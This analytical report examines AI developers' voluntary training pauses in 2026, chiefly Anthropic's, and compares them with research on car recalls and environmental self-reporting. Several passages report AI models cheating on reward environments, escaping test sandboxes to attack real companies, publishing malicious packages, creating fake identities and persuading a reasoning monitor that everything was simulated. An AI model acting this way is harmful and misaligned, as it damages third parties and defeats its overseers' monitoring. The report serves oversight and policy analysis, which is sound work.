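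The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would help outsiders the most in judging a training pause. Under it, government evaluators working inside OpenAI could have seen that the halt began on 20 September, watched the containment tests, and reported the restart on the day it happened. The bill would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, giving them a financial reason not to restart too early. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have applied until the middle of 2028.

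## Anthropic's pauses in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. Between April and August, it still voluntarily paused some training tasks, product development and security tests. None of these pauses cut off customers' access to a model, though a government order did in June.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of the company's safety policy, presents the change to that promise as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

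In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026).

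Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote cited by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep, but they also thought an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the risks serious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders simply saw a broken commitment.

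Anthropic still says it would delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In the first, all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. In the second, Anthropic is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second delay could end as soon as Anthropic loses its lead, even if the danger remains. Anthropic would judge for itself whether either situation applied, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

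### The April freeze and the 150 engineers

Reinforcement learning trains models in environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were making environments faster than its systems could vet them, and some of the environments rewarded models for cheating. The company also found that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

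In April, Anthropic imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments used in its main training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Anthropic didn't say that training itself stopped. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and each one had to be fixed and given a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

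That condition is better than a fixed number of weeks because it applies to each faulty task. But Anthropic wrote the standard, issued the certificates and published neither. It admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which is a reason for someone else to check a sample. A company that cared only about performance would also want to repair broken tasks, so the freeze is weak evidence of restraint.

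Anthropic offered an experiment as evidence that the repairs mattered for safety. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that bad environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but they would make up a far smaller share of a production model's training.

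Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That was nearly 3% of its staff, based on a July LinkedIn count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some researchers moved too, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic said it set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and that most had met them by early summer. It listed security improvements, such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it didn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether a team went back because it had met them or because the company needed its next product.

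### Security tests that reached real companies

On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its records of cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. When it found evidence that Claude models had reached the internet, it stopped all such tests the same day. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed both the halt and three intrusions into real organisations.

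An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

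Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models "for several weeks". It disclosed the pause on 31 August, after most reinforcement learning had resumed, without giving its dates.

| Work inside Anthropic | Condition for resuming | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to training environments, frozen in April | Flagged environments fixed and recertified; the standard is unpublished | Freeze over |
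| Most new product features, paused from April | Exit criteria for each team; unpublished | Most teams had met them by early summer |
| Internal cyber evaluations, stopped on 23 July | None published in advance; new monitoring and stronger isolation described afterwards | Running again |
| External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, stopped on 23 July | A list of practices for outside testers, published with news of the restart | Running again |
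| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | A new monitor that blocks escape attempts; for the rest, manual review or an updated monitor | Most reinforcement learning resumed; some high-risk environments still paused |

The list for outside testers is the most useful of these conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the listed practices, so several outside bodies would know if it had let tests restart without them. By default, tests should run without internet access, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere. They should also monitor each run and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.

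Outside observers have no comparable view of the training environments. Anthropic said the remaining steps were manual review and a better monitor, but didn't say what result would permanently keep an environment out of training.

Even careful readers could misunderstand what Anthropic had paused. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models, when it had paused only the higher-risk environments. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reported that external evaluations had no restart date, although Anthropic had written that they had already resumed.

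### "No pause needed", during a pause

Axios reported that Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August and said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be required if it followed the safeguards in the report. The reinforcement learning pause was almost certainly in force at about that time. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and had resumed most of this training by 31 August, so a pause of at least three weeks between those dates must have included 14 August or ended the day before.

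Both statements can be true. The August position was about whether the models' growing abilities required a general halt. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company told Axios that the narrower pauses gave it time to install monitoring and strengthen its test environments. But on 14 August a reader comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would have concluded that only OpenAI had found it necessary to stop any training, an impression that one sentence about the halted environments would have corrected.

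The condition "if the safeguards are followed" also mattered more than it seemed to, because Anthropic disclosed in the same Risk Report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was less confident than before in its assessment of one unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

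### A new diagnosis after the restart

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September. It now thought the models had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

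The company had also missed a fourth incident, from January. After finding it, staff widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training and could not identify a single root cause. By then it had restarted most of the reinforcement learning. This resembles the Comet's return to service, except that Anthropic knew how the models had reached the internet and could close that route. But in a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub. Closing the accidental route would not prevent this behavior when a model is allowed to use the internet.

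In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At a 30% rate, a model has a 97% chance of taking such an action at least once in ten independent runs. Safety in such tests therefore still depends heavily on containment and monitoring. Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

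These admissions are the strongest part of Anthropic's disclosure. The company contradicted its own more flattering account within six weeks and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

### The METR review

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents. METR would get wide-ranging access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than OpenAI's, which limited METR and Redwood Research to about two and a half weeks of events.

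METR seems not to have published its findings by early December. The initial eight-week agreement would have ended by about 4 November, but the two sides could extend it. Anthropic restarted its tests and most of its training without a published outside judgement on the repairs, though a long investigation isn't a bad sign in itself.

Readers could confuse this review with METR's other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning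 threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal. If similar terms apply to the incident review, the public may get METR's conclusions without much of the evidence for them.

### The halt that Anthropic didn't choose

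On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The stated reason was national security. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to make sure it complied, and a US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

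The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders couldn't compare its terms with whatever had changed by the end of the month.

This halt was much easier to observe than the voluntary ones, since any customer could see that the models were gone. It also took products off sale, whereas Anthropic's own pauses left its products available. The company released updated versions of Fable and Mythos around 1 September, a day or so after disclosing those pauses, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The June order is no evidence of Anthropic's caution, because the company had no choice, but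 it shows that the government could take a frontier model off the market within hours without any of the new laws Congress was considering.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development would require. They wanted to make a later slowdown possible and didn't call for an immediate one. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Fortune (2026) reported. Both companies endorsed the letter.

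The letter and Anthropic's February change both rest on the argument that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But the comparison may not fit developers who would sincerely prefer a joint pause.

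Suppose such a developer assigns a value of 3 to a joint pause, 2 to continuing while its rival pauses, 1 to both continuing, and 0 to pausing alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival has really paused, pausing is worth 3*p* and continuing is worth 1 + *p*, so the developer should pause only if *p* is more than one half. Verification can be enough in this case because it raises *p*. If continuing while the rival pauses were worth 4 instead of 2, the developer would continue even if it were certain that its rival had paused, and only a penalty would change its choice.

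In its August post, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Critics doubted that the companies' pauses so far were significant. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said a "unilateral temporary pause" would not be enough and called on governments to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Gizmodo accused the companies of supporting a coordinated slowdown only in words while continuing to train and release models. Mowshowitz reported that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought even the letter understated the danger. Soares argued that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

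Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's actions that summer support this criticism. Nobody could have predicted the reinforcement learning pause from Anthropic's safety policy, because neither of the situations in which the company had promised a delay prompted the pause. Outsiders also could not have checked when it began or ended.

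There is still a case for acting alone. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it must, Axios reported in August. Anthropic stopped its riskiest training environments for several weeks and remained competitive. Fear of falling behind is a serious objection to halting all frontier training for a year, but a weak one to halting a dangerous part of it until the company fixes it.

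The collective action problem also doesn't explain the missing dates and criteria. Anthropic doesn't need any rival's agreement to commit to stopping any kind of test or training in which a model reaches an outsider's systems, to announce each halt on the day it begins, or to name who must approve the restart.

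## What studies of recalls and self-reporting show

Anyone who judges a company by one pause has to guess what it would have done without pausing. Researchers who study car recalls and environmental violations have hundreds or thousands of cases, so they can compare firms that acted voluntarily with firms that did not. On average, firms improve after they admit specific faults without waiting for a regulator to force them. This improvement depends on which firms volunteer and what they admit. Firms that only sign a general promise of good conduct mostly don't improve.

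### Carmakers that recall before they have to

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examines every recall between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States, to test whether companies learn more from voluntary recalls or government-ordered ones. A company that chooses to act may study the fault more seriously, while one under orders may become defensive. But an order may also push a complacent company to look harder.

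Carmakers' later involuntary recalls fell more after a voluntary recall than after an involuntary one. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of the difference to companies learning less deeply from recalls they were ordered to make. The effect also differed between generalist carmakers, which serve a broad market, and specialists, so the average may not describe a particular company well.

The main weakness is the use of involuntary recalls to measure learning. Suppose a carmaker finds ten serious defects a year, recalls cars voluntarily for six of them, and waits for the regulator to act on the other four. If its lawyers then persuade it to recall cars voluntarily for nine, its involuntary recalls fall by 75%, from four to one, though its cars have as many defects as before. The company would have learned how to deal with its regulator without necessarily learning how to build a safer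 car. Drivers would still benefit, because they would probably get their repairs sooner.

The label "voluntary" is also imprecise. US law requires a carmaker that knows of a safety defect to report it and fix the cars, so a voluntary recall is one the regulator did not have to force. For example, a broadcaster called Waymo's school-bus recall voluntary, although NHTSA had already opened an investigation. If many recalls in the voluntary group followed official pressure, the two groups were more alike than their names suggest, and the benefit of volunteering could be larger than measured.

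Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affected how many voluntary recalls manufacturers made for severe defects but had no such effect on involuntary recalls. A company's decision to recall a product voluntarily therefore partly reflects how closely journalists are watching it.

### Plants that report their own violations

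Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Under this Audit Policy, a company must normally report a violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. The company must have found the violation through its own systematic checks, before a regulator or anyone else was likely to find it. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

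Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether firms that report their own violations also police themselves. Facilities that reported violations and committed to self-policing later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections and other enforcement away from these facilities, which the improvement seemed to justify.

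In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short explain why a confession might be more informative than a promise. A plant has to pay for internal audits, and confessing then risks drawing a regulator's attention to everything else it does. A badly run plant has more to fear from that attention, so a confession can signal that a plant is well run. Signing a code of conduct is a weaker signal because it is about equally easy for good and bad firms.

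Companies that report their own mistakes risk attracting regulators' attention. One EPA inspector said a confession would make her less suspicious of a company, but another said a facility that makes a mistake in one area "is probably making mistakes in other areas".

The study measured whether the audits worked by counting abnormal events that released toxic chemicals, such as ruptured tanks and spills from overfilling. A count of violations found by inspectors could have fallen merely because inspectors visited less often, whereas spills happen whether or not an inspector is there. But US plants generally report their own toxic releases, so the measure still depends on their honesty.

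The average covers two groups with different results. In the 2008 version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer toxic accidents among facilities with clean past records, but no such evidence among those with a history of violations. This doesn't prove there was no effect in the second group, particularly if that group was small, but it is a reason to be careful with a confession from a company with past violations.

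The same two researchers found firmer evidence on this point in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), a study of US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

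A company can face close inspection or explicit threats without facing both. A plant that expects frequent visits has a continuing reason to do what it said, while one that promised reform to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once that penalty is no longer likely. The study's weakness is that regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, so the closely watched plants may have differed in other ways.

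By this standard, Sarepta's full halt of Elevidys in July 2025 began badly, because the company agreed to it only to preserve its relationship with the FDA. But the FDA was watching closely. When AI developers paused training in 2026, they were under less explicit threat, and no US agency was routinely inspecting their work.

### What firms confess to, and why they confess

Most violations that companies reported to the EPA were small. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared cases filed under the Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators found. More than 90% of the self-reported violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Emissions violations were less common among them than among those regulators found.

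One innocent explanation is that an internal audit can find a missing form more easily than a slow leak. Stafford (2007), in *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, considered a less flattering explanation, that some confessions may be red herrings. A company could admit to late paperwork hoping that inspectors would trust it and not look for something worse.

Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, found that firms mostly reported themselves when they feared a regulator would catch them.

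*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased self-reporting. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had broken environmental law in the same period without using the policy. Large companies were more likely than small ones to report themselves.

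The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. The second 551 companies were sampled because somebody had discovered their violations. Regulators are more likely to discover violations at companies they inspect, so these companies had probably been inspected more than a typical firm. If inspections also prompted the first 551 to report their own violations, both groups would have been inspected often, and the effect of inspections on self-reporting would be hard to see.

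### Does it matter that volunteers are different?

Firms that report their own violations may have complied better from the start, or may already have been improving. A plant might hire a careful new manager who reports an old violation and replaces the leaking tanks in the same month. Its record would improve after the report, but the manager would have caused both the report and the improvement.

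Chance can also make self-reporting appear to reduce spills. A plant that averages two spills a year will occasionally have five. If embarrassment leads its managers to report them after the bad year, they can expect about two spills the next year, a fall of 60%, even if they run the plant the same way. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing the plant with others that had an equally bad year but didn't self-report. It is harder to find a comparison plant that had also just hired a similar manager.

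This selection problem is serious for a government that wants to know whether encouraging confessions will make plants safer, but much less so for an outsider who only wants to know which plants to trust. If careful managers confess and careless ones don't, a confession identifies a careful manager even if confessing improves nothing, which is also how costly signals work.

But the prediction holds only while the same sorts of firm keep volunteering. Toffel and Short complain that regulators, eager to attract participants, often make voluntary programmes so easy to join that joining no longer distinguishes members from other firms.

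Too much legal protection for companies that come forward can also make the underlying problem worse. Guerrero and Innes compared state laws that protected companies which audited themselves, using data on industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. Keeping audit findings confidential and granting limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies that expected to escape punishment had less reason to prevent pollution. States choose their own laws, so those with sweeping immunity may have differed in other ways, but the result is plausible. A government that wants AI developers to report escapes promptly could reduce the penalty for those that do, while still holding them liable for the damage.

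### A chemical industry code without penalties

The best-known failure of voluntary action is Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical industry association began in 1989 to improve the industry's poor public image. The association's members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety management.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the pollution records of US chemical plants whose owners had joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, with those of plants whose owners had not. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit penalties for members that ignore the rules.

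A company with a dirty record has the most to gain in reputation from joining the programme, and its plants may also be the hardest to clean up. If so, members' slow progress doesn't prove that joining made them worse. Even so, outsiders could not have used membership to identify the companies that were about to improve.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), a later review, explains why such codes attract free riders. When one chemical company has a disaster, the public blames the whole industry, so every company gains if the others behave well. Each can benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving its competitors to pay for it. AI developers that jointly endorse restraint face a similar temptation.

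The industry association objected that the study was out of date. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that by 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a more modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. These changes partly addressed the criticism, but as he described it, the outside verification covered security, whereas King and Lenox had measured pollution. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

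Restraint can succeed with little compulsion when it is profitable. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes lobster fishermen in South Australia who reduced their catch limits and made more money, because the lobsters they left behind produced more eggs. An AI developer that leaves its computers idle for two weeks gets no such return, and its competitors can keep operating.

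### How investors respond to a prompt recall

A company that hides a fault may be protecting its share price. Researchers measure a recall's effect on that price with an event study, which subtracts the change expected from the overall market's movement. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of a recall, the shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3.2%, the abnormal return is minus two percentage points, which researchers attribute to the recall.

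Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, applied this method to recalls of US consumer products between 1996 and 2007. Investors reacted worse when companies moved early to deal with a problem (proactive recalls) than when they waited (passive recalls), regardless of the characteristics of the firm and the product. Chen and his colleagues suggest that investors treated speed as bad news, reasoning that a company would act so quickly only if it expected very large losses.

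The investors may sometimes have been right. If companies act fastest on the defects they privately consider the worst, the share price should fall further after a prompt recall even if nobody minds the promptness. The study could adjust for the type of product but not for what the managers knew. Either way, managers can expect a larger immediate fall in the share price if they announce a fault promptly. For a company worth $20 billion, one extra percentage point is $200 million of market value.

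Other evidence suggests the incentive is weaker. Researchers found the opposite pattern in China, where investors punished passive recalls more than proactive ones. A related study, *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction*, found that recalls cost Chinese companies more than American ones, but it covered only 29 announcements between 2002 and 2008, so a few bad recalls could change the average.

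The period over which researchers measure the loss probably matters more. MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary of research on 280 recalls, reports that starting a recall voluntarily and working to put things right afterwards were best for a company's long-term value. A prompt recall may therefore benefit long-term shareholders but hurt an executive whose bonus depends on this quarter's share price.

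Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note in a review of recall research that managers may also suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects. But silence may gain a manager very little. Sarepta left the third death out of its July announcement, which delayed the fall in its share price by two days and probably made the fall worse.

Companies can also try to make a recall less conspicuous. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* describes a study of 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013, which found that 73% came in clusters. The researchers suspected that carmakers were waiting for a competitor to go first so that their own recalls would attract less attention. Clusters can also have innocent causes, since several carmakers may buy the same faulty airbag or check their own cars after hearing about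 a rival's defect. Anthropic's disclosure of its own intrusions soon after OpenAI's is consistent with a sincere search, but the news also did Anthropic less damage than it would have if Anthropic had gone first.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer, so neither risked an immediate drop in its stock price, though both had private investors to reassure.

### Applying the evidence to a pause

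A carmaker that announces a recall knows the defect and can count the cars that have it, and owners will complain if the repair doesn't work. A pause often begins before anyone has defined the defect, and a pause in training may concern a model that no customer has used. The finding that carmakers learn more from voluntary recalls therefore applies best to Waymo's software repairs and the aircraft inspections, and only loosely to a developer trying to find out why its models keep escaping.

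The evidence on self-reporting is closer to the AI cases, since a plant's managers and an AI developer both have to disclose something outsiders might otherwise never see. But the Audit Policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have put the public in imminent danger, which would rule out the crashes and deaths behind most of the older pauses. Its other conditions help test how far the favourable findings might apply to milder cases.

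| Condition in the EPA's policy | Waymo's school-bus fault, 2025 | OpenAI's model escape, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds the violation through its own checks | Apparently not; a news report prompted the federal investigation | Yes, through automatic monitoring |
| It reports within 21 days | It filed a recall 54 days after the investigation began | The public learned within about a week |
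| It corrects the problem, usually within 60 days | It finished the update in 31 days, but violations continued | It resumed training after 11 days, relying on its own tests |
| It has had no similar violation in recent years | Unclear | No; its agents had escaped in July |

OpenAI meets every condition except the last, which Toffel and Short's results make the most important. They found that self-reporting predicted improvement among plants with clean records, and OpenAI no longer had a clean record. Outsiders should still give its candour in September some weight, but less than they would give the same candour from a developer reporting its first escape.

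There have been too few AI pauses so far to test these ideas on them directly. Suppose the problem that prompted a pause returned within a year after 20% of pauses with published exit criteria and 40% of pauses without them. Researchers would need about 80 pauses of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need records of when each pause began and ended, what prompted it and whether the problem returned.

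People easily neglect to check whether a safety programme works. The FAA launched its confidential system for reporting aviation hazards in 1975. Almost thirty years later, there was still no formal national programme to evaluate it, according to a US government audit that Toffel and Short cite.
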